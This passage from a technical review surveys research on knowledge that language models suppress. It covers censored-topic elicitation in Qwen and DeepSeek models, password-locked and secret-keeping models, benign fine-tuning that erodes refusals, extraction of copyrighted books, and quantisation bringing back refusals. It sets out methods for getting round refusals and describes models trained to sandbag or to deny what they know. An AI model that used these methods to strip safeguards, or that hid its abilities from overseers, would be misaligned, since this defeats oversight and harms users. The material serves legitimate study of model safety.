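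Shrivastava and Holtzman's study is good evidence that post-training doesn't remove the associations a model would use to build an answer it refuses to give. It covers only numerical attributes in fairly small models, so it can't show whether a model has kept an account of an event.

### False answers about censored topics

Questions about politically censored topics can have answers that are easy to check. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (March 2026), Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues tested two of Alibaba's models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 12 topics that China censors, including the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often answered falsely but sometimes answered the same questions correctly, which was the first sign that they had the information.

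The researchers generated 960 questions, asked Qwen3-32B each one five times, and kept the 100 with the least accurate answers. They used 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. They counted a refusal as better than a false statement when selecting questions, so the test contains mostly questions that the models answer falsely. Qwen3-32B refused in only 6.4% of its replies, and the smaller model in 17.6%. The study is therefore better evidence about answers that repeat the official line than about refusals.

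To build an answer key, the researchers put each question 20 times to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which does not censor these topics. They split the answers into single facts, kept those that appeared at least three times, and had a Google model check them. This produced more than 1,500 facts. For a question about the symbols people use to remember the events of June 1989, the key includes candles, the Goddess of Democracy statue and the image of Tank Man.

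Each model then answered every question ten times, and the Google model judged whether each reply mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact. The researchers compared ordinary replies with those they got using several kinds of technique. One was fine-tuning the model on examples of honesty about unrelated matters. Another was changing the format so that the model no longer replied in its usual assistant role. A third was putting answers to unrelated questions earlier in the conversation. They also tried the last two on larger models, including an updated version of DeepSeek's R1.

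| Model | Technique | Facts in an average reply (%) | Facts across ten replies (%) | Replies contradicting a fact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 44.9 | 68.8 | 36.6 |
| | Honesty training | 55.4 | 77.3 | 32.9 |
| | Change of format | 53.5 | 85.1 | 16.9 |
| | Unrelated examples | 72.3 | 85.9 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 14.1 | 26.5 | 45.4 |
| | Honesty training | 52.3 | 73.2 | 37.0 |
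| | Change of format | 29.2 | 60.9 | 29.4 |
| | Unrelated examples | 33.7 | 49.7 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 14.8 | 26.1 | 37.6 |
| | Change of format | 61.8 | 86.7 | 5.6 |
| | Unrelated examples | 74.4 | 92.0 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | None | 82.0 | 97.8 | 3.9 |

In the column for ten replies, a fact counts as found if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. By that measure, R1 revealed about a quarter of the facts when asked normally and about nine-tenths when unrelated examples came before the question, with the same weights both times.

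No technique removed all the falsehoods. Even after honesty training, the smaller Qwen model contradicted at least one fact in more than a third of its replies. Removing the refusal direction nearly eliminates refusals of harmful requests in many models. Here it cut outright refusals to below 1% in both Qwen models, but the smaller one then contradicted at least one fact in 57.8% of its replies, up from 45.4%. In that model, the mechanism that produces the official line seems at least partly separate from the one that produces refusals.

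Casademunt and colleagues argue that the recovered facts must have come from inside the models, because the techniques used no material about the sensitive topics. They also considered whether honesty training might have passed on knowledge from a Western model that wrote the examples, but examples written by the Qwen models themselves generally worked better, which counts against this. Why the techniques work is less certain. Ordinary chat placed earlier in the conversation also made answers more truthful, so the examples may work mainly by disrupting the censorship, and their honesty may add little.

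The researchers also tested whether the models could recognise their own false answers. They showed each model a reply it had written, presented it as another model's work, and asked whether it was accurate. They excluded replies that were hard to label as true or false. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of false replies a model judges inaccurate and the share of true replies it judges accurate, so guessing scores 50%. Qwen3-32B scored 86.3%, close to the 91.8% that GPT-4.1 mini scored on the same replies. The smaller model scored 83.2%, compared with 96.3% for GPT-4.1 mini, mostly because it rejected 29% of the truthful replies.

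The scores depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked the models directly whether their last reply had been inaccurate or biased, Qwen3-32B's score fell to 75.3% and the smaller model's fell to 34.4%, well below chance. A model's denial that it has said anything false is therefore poor evidence about what it knows. Even the high scores don't prove that a model knows the correct account, because it might recognise an official-line answer by its tone.

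### Models with planted secrets

With Qwen or R1, researchers have to infer that the knowledge is there. If they hide something in a model themselves, they know it is there and can test whether their methods find it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well on tasks such as programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions when a prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden skills without the password.

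Fine-tuning on a small number of good solutions usually restored the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to restore most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Examples from one subject also restored performance in others, sometimes even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. So little training is very unlikely to have taught the models these skills from scratch.

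The study also shows that a search for hidden skills can miss some that are present. When the researchers had no good solutions to train the models on, they used reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer only if the model happens to produce one. In mathematics, the locked models imitated a model so weak that they rarely gave correct answers. Much of their skill therefore stayed hidden, and an auditor using only this method would have underestimated what they could do.

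Most of these locks came from brief fine-tuning, which might make them unusually easy to undo. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models on an artificial task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had learned the task before being locked, but the amount was still small. The researchers caution that the skills hidden in their models may be easier to bring out than naturally acquired ones, because they had first trained the models specifically to be good at the tasks.

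Planted facts are closer to refused answers. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three kinds of secret-keeping model. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The second follows an encoded instruction without revealing it. The third gives advice suited to a user of one sex but denies knowing the user's sex. For the first and third, the training text never stated the secret, so the model had to infer it from the examples.

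Before looking for the secrets, the researchers confirmed that the models had learned them. They gave each model a task that required its secret, such as choosing between two answers when the right one depended on the user's sex. The secret-keeping models did about as well as ordinary models that had been told the secret, while ordinary models that had not been told it scored at or near chance.

A smaller language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess each secret. When the researchers wrote the opening of a reply and let the secret-keeping model continue it, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's sex. The secret word was harder to recover, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that word. Information from the hidden states also helped, but less. The same information from the original model, before it was trained to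 keep secrets, did not help, except slightly with the encoded instruction, which that model could already partly decode. This comparison rules out luck and general hints in the conversation as explanations for the auditor's success.

Cywiński and colleagues also found that a model asked directly for its secret can refuse without any trace of the secret appearing in the hidden states for that reply. Someone who probes the hidden states only during a refusal could therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't have the information. Shrivastava and Holtzman avoided this problem by taking their hidden states from a harmless sentence that gave the model nothing to refuse.

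Planted secrets can also be too easy to find. For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the models only on examples related to the secret, which left traces of it in hidden states where they would not normally appear. Methods that read hidden states then worked unrealistically well on the secret-word model. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as many unrelated examples. Even so, each secret came from one short round of fine-tuning, and knowledge acquired throughout pretraining may be harder to locate.

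### Recovered or guessed

A correct answer from a model that used to refuse may be a memory, an inference from other things it knows, or a lucky guess. Repeated questioning makes lucky guesses more likely. If a model has probability p of guessing correctly each time, the chance that at least one of k independent answers is right is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has learned only the decade of an event and picks a year from it at random, each answer has a 10% chance of being right. The chance of at least one right answer is 65% over ten answers and 99.5% over 50. One correct reply among many is therefore weak evidence that the information is still in the model, unless the answer is very hard to guess.

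Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, designed a test to address this problem. They chose 2,150 facts from Wikipedia that a reader could not guess from the surrounding text. They gave each model the original passage up to where the fact appears and counted the fact as stored if the model supplied it correctly in most of eight attempts. They didn't let the models reason first, because reasoning can produce an answer that was never stored. They used a stricter test for whether a model knew a fact, requiring it to answer correctly across different wordings and in both directions (for example, which band first played at a certain club, and at which club a certain band first played).

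A model knew a fact without reasoning, despite failing the test for storage, in fewer than 0.5% of cases. Consistently correct answers to hard-to-guess questions are therefore good evidence of stored knowledge. Wrong answers are not good evidence that the knowledge is missing, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not reliably recall 25% to 33% without reasoning. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

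Some stored answers almost never come out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

The researchers asked three models about 1,700 questions with answers that are hard to guess, such as the name of a person's spouse or the maker of a product, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of about 76%. Ranking answers by how likely Gemma was to write them put the correct answer above the incorrect one in three of eight pairs. A linear probe on Gemma's hidden states ranked all eight pairs correctly.

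On average across the three models, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best method based on the models' output probabilities. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues point out that recognising a wrong answer doesn't require knowing the right one, so they compare all the candidates for a question instead of judging each alone. The Qwen models that identified their own false replies may likewise have done so without knowing the right answers.

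An answer is also weak evidence if the researchers supplied it. In an example from Greenblatt and colleagues, a model that translates French words after receiving a French–English dictionary has not shown that it already knew them. Casademunt and colleagues mostly avoided this problem, since neither their training examples nor their added conversations concerned the censored topics. However, their change of format implied that the official account was incomplete, which might have encouraged a model to guess at criticisms of the government.

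Some facts in their answer key would be easy to guess in this way. Candles are common at memorials everywhere, and a model could easily suppose that the lack of a transparent investigation had fed public suspicion of the police. But a model is unlikely to guess the Goddess of Democracy, or that Charter 08, a Chinese manifesto for democratic reform, was inspired by Czechoslovakia's Charter 77. GPT-4.1 mini gives a ceiling for the scores, but there is no floor from a model that never learned these facts, so nobody can say how many of the recovered ones were guesses. Guessing could account for part of R1's rise from 26% to about 90%, but probably not most of it, because guessing would also produce more mistakes, and the share of R1's replies that contradicted a fact fell from 37.6% to between 5.6% and 13.1%.

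## What further fine-tuning does to refusals and to the knowledge behind them

People usually fine-tune an existing model to make it better at a particular job, such as answering medical questions or solving mathematics problems. The training examples contain nothing about harmful requests or censored topics. Even so, the resulting model often refuses less than the original and sometimes produces text that the original refused to produce.

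### Weaker refusals from harmless data

In an early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then tested them on 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 scoring the replies. Fine-tuning on a small number of openly harmful examples removed most refusals. Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers, also weakened refusals, but less.

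In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took two post-trained models from 2024 and fine-tuned all the weights of each on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe replies to 6.2% of harmful requests before this training and 75.4% afterwards. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B went from 7.3% to 63.6%. Fine-tuning on Dolly instead had much the same effect. Extra safety training beforehand offered little protection. A copy of Llama first trained on about 10,000 more refusals went from 0% to 59.6%.

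How often a fine-tuned model complies with unsafe requests depends partly on chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the examples and other chance details. They trained a small Llama model and a Mistral model on versions of Alpaca and Dolly without any safety-related questions, then tested them on 440 unsafe requests. Both models complied more often after every kind of training, but the amount varied between runs. After four passes through Dolly, one copy of the Llama model complied with about 73% of the requests and another with about 82%. A difference of a few points between two fine-tuned models is therefore weak evidence about the effect of their training data.

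Specialised training often has a similar effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals in a Gemma model and a Llama model, though less than fine-tuning on harmful examples did. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two Qwen3 models with medical versions built from them. Safety scores fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the medical models Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than the models they were built from, but UltraMedical was consistently safer.

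### Why a small change is enough

The 2024 work on shallow safety alignment showed that refusal training mainly affects the first few words of a reply. Nearly all harmless fine-tuning examples begin by answering the question, so training on them makes a model more likely to begin that way in general. Once it has begun to comply, its earlier training does little to stop it.

Guo and colleagues looked for this competition inside Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer, they converted the hidden state into scores for possible next words and calculated

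m = (highest score of any refusal word) − (highest score of any compliance word)

A positive m means that refusal words score higher than compliance words. In the safety-trained model, m turned positive near the last layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliance words rose earlier and went higher, so m stayed negative. The tendency to refuse remained, but the tendency to comply was stronger.

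They also asked why refusals give way so much sooner than other abilities. For each of N harmful requests, they computed a gradient gᵢ, which lists how much the log-probability of a refusal changes when each weight moves slightly. They then formed the matrix

F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

and found its largest eigenvalue. This number, which they call sharpness, is the average squared effect on refusals of moving the weights one unit in the most sensitive direction. They calculated the same quantity for correct answers to science questions. Before any extra training, the single most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science answers. Refusal thus depends on fewer directions, and a small movement along one of them can do a lot of damage. After harmless fine-tuning, sharpness in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold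 for science answers.

That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the rise in these gradients could be a consequence of the lost refusals. The gradients are small whenever a model is almost certain to refuse and grow when it becomes less certain. Guo and colleagues also replaced the fine-tuned model's final-layer hidden state with the safety-trained model's, which restored 96.9% of the difference in m. But the model computes its next word directly from that state, so the swap would restore most of the difference wherever in the network the damage began.

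The ease of repair is more persuasive. Ten examples of safe behaviour brought the rate of unsafe replies back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Fine-tuning on ten examples cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals to other harmful requests restored it to about 99%. So few examples could hardly have taught a model from scratch which requests are harmful. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that harmless fine-tuning of models that process sound suppressed refusal but left the detection of harmful content in place.

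Guo and colleagues also cite the finding that starting a reply with "I'm sorry" cut unsafe replies from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with the most safety training. This is weaker evidence, because a refusal phrase has a similar effect on base models with no safety training.

How much fine-tuning weakens refusals also depends on how far the examples differ from what the model would have written itself. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with answers from the Llama model they were training. Refusals weakened far less than with the original answers, and after one pass through the Dolly questions the model had become slightly safer. Training changes the weights in response to prediction errors, and a model makes few large errors on its own text.

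Training on harmless data can also loosen political censorship. Casademunt and colleagues found that plain Alpaca data, which isn't particularly about honesty, made Qwen models' answers more truthful, as did the honesty training that brought out censored facts. The Qwen models became less honest when trained on the same chat questions with answers written by a DeepSeek model, so the source of the answers made the difference.

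### Passages from books the training left out

Losing refusals only removes an obstacle. Researchers testing whether fine-tuning can bring out stored text need material that they can check word for word and that the fine-tuning examples could not have taught. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used copyrighted books in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.

The researchers studied OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, all of which decline to recite long passages from such books when asked directly. They divided books into passages of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise the events in each. They then fine-tuned the three models to turn a summary back into the original passage, a task close to what a commercial writing assistant might do. They tested the models on summaries from 81 other books by 47 authors and collected 100 replies to each summary.

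They scored the replies by coverage:

coverage = (words of the book that fall in a matching run of five or more words) / (all words in the book)

A run could match any part of the book, and the researchers excluded phrases that already appeared in the summary. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.36%, and its longest matching run was 26 words. Smaller checks on the other two models gave similar results.

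In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned each model on an author's books, holding one out for testing. Coverage reached up to 60%. Better imitation of the author's style could partly explain this, so in the second experiment they fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on 51 books by 32 other writers. Coverage exceeded 80% for some of these books, and some unbroken runs exceeded 460 words. According to *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Expand on Summaries Unearths Pretraining Texts*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, coverage was above 40% for 10 of 30 books in the first experiment and 36 of 51 in the second.

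| Author of the training books | Average coverage (%) | Share of covered words in runs of 5–9 words (%) | 10–19 words (%) | 20–49 words (%) | 50 words or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the test book | 35.2 | 89.8 | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Murakami only | 48.5 | 76.6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 5.6 |

The two experiments used different test books, so the higher average in the second row doesn't show that fine-tuning on Murakami works better than fine-tuning on an author's own work. The second experiment included many bestsellers, among them *The Hunger Games* and *The Da Vinci Code*. Across all the test books, coverage rose with popularity, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between coverage and the number of Goodreads ratings. Popular books are quoted more online, and their text probably appears more often in pretraining data.

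Most of the coverage comes from short runs, which are the weakest evidence, because a model that has learned to write like a novelist will produce more five-word phrases that happen to occur in novels. Long runs are much less likely to occur by chance. A writer who could guess each next word correctly half of the time would have about a one in 10¹⁵ chance of getting 50 in a row. GPT-4o's runs of 50 words or more covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. The model could not have learned that text from Murakami's novels, and the summaries only outlined events. Liu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how much a summary overlapped with the original passage and how much text the model reproduced.

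Testing a model on books left out of its fine-tuning helps show whether the fine-tuning revealed text the model already knew or taught it new text. If the researchers had trained a model on *Coraline* and then asked it to recite *Coraline*, a good result would have shown only that the model could learn a book. Because the examples came from other books, the fine-tuning could teach the model to recite, but the words had to come from earlier training. The test in which researchers retrain a model on some facts and question it about others works the same way.

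Two more comparisons support this reading. When fine-tuned on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels, the models reproduced about as much of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* as they had after training on Murakami. Training on machine-written stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long runs. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning has to include text from pretraining to reactivate what the model memorised. The reason for the difference between the Woolf and machine-written results is less certain, though, because simple machine-written stories also differ from Woolf's novels in style and difficulty, and the comparison used a single test book.

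The second comparison uses Llama-3.1-405B, which Meta released in both base and post-trained versions. The base version reached coverage of up to 92.0%, with runs as long as 2,680 words. In the post-trained version, coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%. After fine-tuning on Murakami, it rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Post-training had therefore hidden most of this text without removing it. Coverage also rose for two French novels, although the fine-tuning examples were all in English.

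Of GPT-4o's matching runs longer than 20 words, 39.9% came from a different part of the book than the one summarised. One passage in Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries. These misplaced passages tended to resemble the requested one in meaning, which suggests that the models retrieve stored text by association with people, events and themes. An output filter can still block the recovered text. Gemini often returned an empty reply with a notice that it had recognised a recitation. Because the filter sits outside the model, an empty reply of this kind is not evidence about what the weights store.

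Reciting a novel is an unusual kind of knowledge because it requires exact wording, and the models had probably seen many copies of the best-known books. The study shows that large models can retain text through post-training and produce it again after training on something else, but not how often this happens with rare facts or dangerous procedures.

### What R1-1776 learned

Perplexity took the opposite approach with R1-1776, its retrained version of DeepSeek's R1, by training the model on the censored subjects themselves. According to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, Perplexity built a multilingual classifier to detect about 300 topics listed by its experts, and used it to select 40,000 prompts, excluding any with personal information. It then produced a factual answer to each prompt, with reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the results. Neowin's *Perplexity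 releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes the company as saying that the prompts came from users who had given explicit permission.

The training ended the refusals. Perplexity tested both models on about 1,000 prompts, with people and AI models judging the replies. The original R1 censored its replies to around 85% of the prompts, and R1-1776 censored none. General ability hardly changed. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, R1-1776 scored 79.8% and R1 about 81%, and the two differed by only a few tenths of a point on three other tests. In a separate study of R1's censorship, Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 of their censored prompts to R1-1776 and also found no refusals or stock replies. However, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports that an 8-bit version of the smaller R1-1776 model refused again.

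Naseh and colleagues compared R1-1776's answers for accuracy with those the original R1 gave once they had bypassed its censorship. They used 600 of their prompts, 200 each from Reddit, Twitter and a language model. Two OpenAI models judged which answer was more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer in 58.2% of cases and R1-1776's in 41.8%, while o3 chose the original's in 62.5%.

One question concerned the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin. R1-1776 described him as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08. According to GPT-4.1, he was neither, since his activism began with the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s and he signed the charter but did not write it. The original R1 got these points right.

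With 600 prompts, preferences this lopsided are very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the judges were AI models, and they had to choose one answer even when both were good or both were poor. Naseh and colleagues were also comparing R1-1776 with their own method, and the comparison measures relative accuracy, not how many errors either model made. It does show that the original R1 could often give a better account than the model trained to replace its censored answers.

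Perplexity describes its training of R1-1776 as removing censorship, while *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes it as modifying R1's knowledge of certain topics. Each description fits part of the evidence. R1 clearly held a good deal of the information already, since unrelated examples placed before a question were enough to bring it out, and R1-1776 didn't need to learn those facts again. But the 40,000 training answers covered the same topics as the test, so any particular statement in R1-1776's replies could have come from them. Outsiders can't check this because Perplexity hasn't disclosed where it got its answers and reasoning, as The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* points out.

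The errors also have more than one possible source. Some training answers may have been wrong, or training a model to answer every question on a subject fully and confidently may encourage it to invent details where it has little knowledge. Linking a lesser-known dissident to the two most famous events in the field looks like such an invention, though a single example isn't enough to be sure.

Perplexity could run a better test, based on the design of the book study, by leaving some of the 300 topics out of the training and then asking the model about them. Accurate answers would mean the training had uncovered knowledge, while fluent but wrong answers would mean it had removed only the refusal. Perplexity reports results for its evaluation set as a whole, without separating topics included in the training from those left out, so an accurate answer from R1-1776 is weak evidence that the original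 R1 held the same information.

### Forgetting and lost access

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things it learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and have traditionally explained it as new training overwriting what earlier training stored in the same weights. Guo and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after they fine-tuned all its weights on 100 Alpaca examples, and to 28.0% after 5,000. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options. A low score could mean either that the model lost the knowledge or that it merely stopped using it properly in the test.

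To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

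To see what remained, the researchers took copies of the model at various stages, retrained them briefly on half of the original questions, and tested them on the other half. The facts in the two halves were unrelated, so the retraining could not have supplied the answers. Copies taken after the first 150 steps of training on the new people answered nearly 100% of the test questions correctly, and copies taken at the end of that training answered 96%. The model had kept almost all the facts and lost only the ability to apply them to the questions.

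The researchers named this spurious forgetting and summarised it as

task performance = task alignment + underlying knowledge

where task alignment means the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular task. The equation is a slogan more than a measurement, since neither term on the right has a unit. Zheng and colleagues also found that keeping the lowest layers fixed during later training reduced the loss. Accuracy on the old questions was then 44%, compared with 11% for ordinary training and at most 22% for the other methods they tried.

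In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) investigated how so much knowledge can become inaccessible so quickly. They trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B. The answers about group A came from one half of the possible cities, employers and so on, and the answers about group B came from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on only the new people, and then slowly declined.

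For each fact a about group A, the researchers split the change in the model's scores for possible answers into two parts:

z_a(t) − z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)

Here z_a(t) is the list of scores after t steps of fine-tuning, c(t) is the average change across all facts of the same type, and v_a(t) is the part specific to that fact. When they subtracted c(t), the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained, so the model recalled the old facts almost perfectly. Early fine-tuning had pushed all the answers in the same direction, towards B's half. The correct answers about group A were still distinguishable from one another, but answers from B's half now outscored them.

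The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales each hidden state to a standard size. As the common shift grows, it takes up more of that fixed size, and the details that distinguish one fact from another shrink. This helps at first, because the model's details about the new people are wrong. Once the model has learned the right ones, the shift obscures them, so training reduces it and the old facts become readable again. Meanwhile, the changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause lasting loss.

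The researchers then tested OLMo 2 1B, a small model pretrained on real text, using facts it had answered correctly before fine-tuning. When they taught it arbitrary facts about invented people, recall of the old facts fell, recovered and then slowly declined, as in the artificial model. When they taught it which companies made certain real products, recall fell and never recovered. A product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the common shift remained useful and training did not reverse it. But much of the missing knowledge was still in the model. Removing the single largest direction from the change to each weight matrix brought back most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

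Fine-tuning can thus hide many facts at once and gradually destroy some of them, with the balance depending on the data and the length of training. These experiments used small models and facts that nobody had trained the models to refuse, and OLMo 2 is the only pretrained model in the second study. They give good reason to doubt that a drop in a test score proves knowledge was lost, but they don't show that all such drops are reversible. For example, when Guo and colleagues restored refusals in Llama after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, its MMLU score rose by at most about two points. The rest of the missing score may reflect real damage, or a loss of access that safety examples could not repair.

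### Small add-on weights

Many people who adapt a model on their own computers never change its original weights. They use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights alongside the existing ones. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

where W stays fixed and training changes only B and A. These two matrices are long and thin, so they contain few numbers. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With B only 16 columns wide and A only 16 rows high, the two together hold about 131,000, which is less than 1% as many.

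A LoRA add-on can change what the model does, including whether it refuses, but it leaves the original weights, W, unchanged. Removing the add-on restores the original model, with the same knowledge and refusals.

Guo and colleagues compared LoRA with fine-tuning of all the weights, using the same harmless Alpaca data:

| Model | Weights trained | Unsafe replies before, after 100 and after 5,000 examples (%) | MMLU score at the same points (%) |
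|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | 6.2, 75.4, 71.2 | 68.6, 55.0, 28.0 |
| | LoRA add-on | 6.2, 2.4, 44.8 | 68.6, 68.2, 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All | 7.3, 63.6, 57.9 | 74.3, 69.7, 50.6 |
| | LoRA add-on | 7.3, 4.5, 9.1 | 74.3, 74.2, 71.7 |

Fine-tuning with LoRA on 100 examples left refusals intact in both models. With 5,000 examples, Llama lost many of its refusals while its MMLU score fell by only about three points, so a model can keep nearly all its measured knowledge and still become much less likely to refuse. Qwen kept more of its refusals. The smaller changes may be partly because LoRA learned less from the same examples. LoRA does not reliably protect refusals, since Fraser and colleagues and the mathematics experiment in *RefusalGuard* both used it and found substantial losses.

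LoRA also strengthens the evidence from the book study. Liu and colleagues used it to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3.1, which left the model's own weights unchanged, and the add-on learned only from the training books. The long passages that the adapted model reproduced from other authors' books must therefore have been in the original weights, which anyone can download.

Publishers sometimes add BA to the original weights W and release the sum as a single file. Users then can't switch the add-on off. To restore the original behaviour, they need either the original weights or a separate copy of the add-on to subtract.

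## What quantisation does to refusals and to suppressed knowledge

Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the chat models that run on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by someone other than the developer. The makers generally check that the copy is still capable but assume that it still refuses the same requests. However, quantisation can change what a model refuses and bring back knowledge that later training had hidden.

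### Rounding to a grid

The simplest form of quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a fixed step:

stored value = step × round(weight / step)

With a step of 0.01, quantisation rounds a weight of 0.1234 to 0.12. If fine-tuning had raised the weight by 0.0008 before this rounding, to 0.1242, the stored value would still be 0.12 and the change would be lost. If fine-tuning had raised it by 0.003, to 0.1264, the stored value would be 0.13, so the stored change would be 0.01, more than three times the real one.

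The step depends on the number of bits, N, and on the largest weight in the group that shares a scaling factor:

step = (largest absolute weight) / 2ᴺ⁻¹

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the largest weight is 200. Quantisation then rounds each weight to a multiple of 25 at 4 bits, or of about 1.56 at 8 bits. The 8-bit steps are 16 times smaller, so they preserve much smaller changes.

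Some small changes survive rounding, however. A weight of 0.1249 is just below the rounding boundary at 0.125, so the same increase of 0.0008 changes its stored value from 0.12 to 0.13. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, about 8% of them will cross one, and each of those will change by 0.01, which is 12.5 times the intended change. The other 92% won't change at all, so the average stored change is still 0.0008. Fine-tuning therefore survives in a noisy form, and what happens to the behaviour depends on how much noise it can tolerate.

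### The uncensored model that refused again

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* compared two versions of Perplexity's 70-billion-weight R1-1776 model, one at 16 bits and one at 8. The researchers used an automated search to collect topics the model might refuse, then tried six requests on each and counted a topic as refused if at least half failed. The 8-bit version refused ten clusters of politically sensitive topics that the 16-bit version did not refuse, including Taiwan and Tibet, human rights, and China's political system.

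When the researchers asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the 16-bit version reasoned about the question and described them. The 8-bit version skipped its reasoning and gave the same apology as the original R1. Perplexity's training had evidently left R1's refusal in the weights, where a small change could bring it back. The apology is little evidence of what the 8-bit version knew, which the researchers did not test separately. But that version was made from a model that could describe the protests, and 8-bit rounding normally does little harm to stored facts.

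Perplexity's service ran the compressed version for a time, as an engineer at the company confirmed to the researchers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship in R1-1776 when they tested it through the same service. The two results are compatible if Naseh and colleagues ran their test after the fix, or if the service gave them the full-size model.

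An online post, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, offers two guesses about the cause. One is that Perplexity's training changed the weights by less than the rounding step, so rounding undid the changes. The other is that DeepSeek trained R1 using 8-bit numbers, so rounding may have moved the model back towards its original behaviour. Nobody appears to have tested either explanation on R1-1776.

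The second explanation fits this model poorly, because its weights come from Meta's Llama, not R1. The first also has a problem, since 8-bit rounding usually preserves fine-tuned behaviour. But one very large weight makes the rounding step coarser for its whole group, so some 8-bit formats may do more damage than others.

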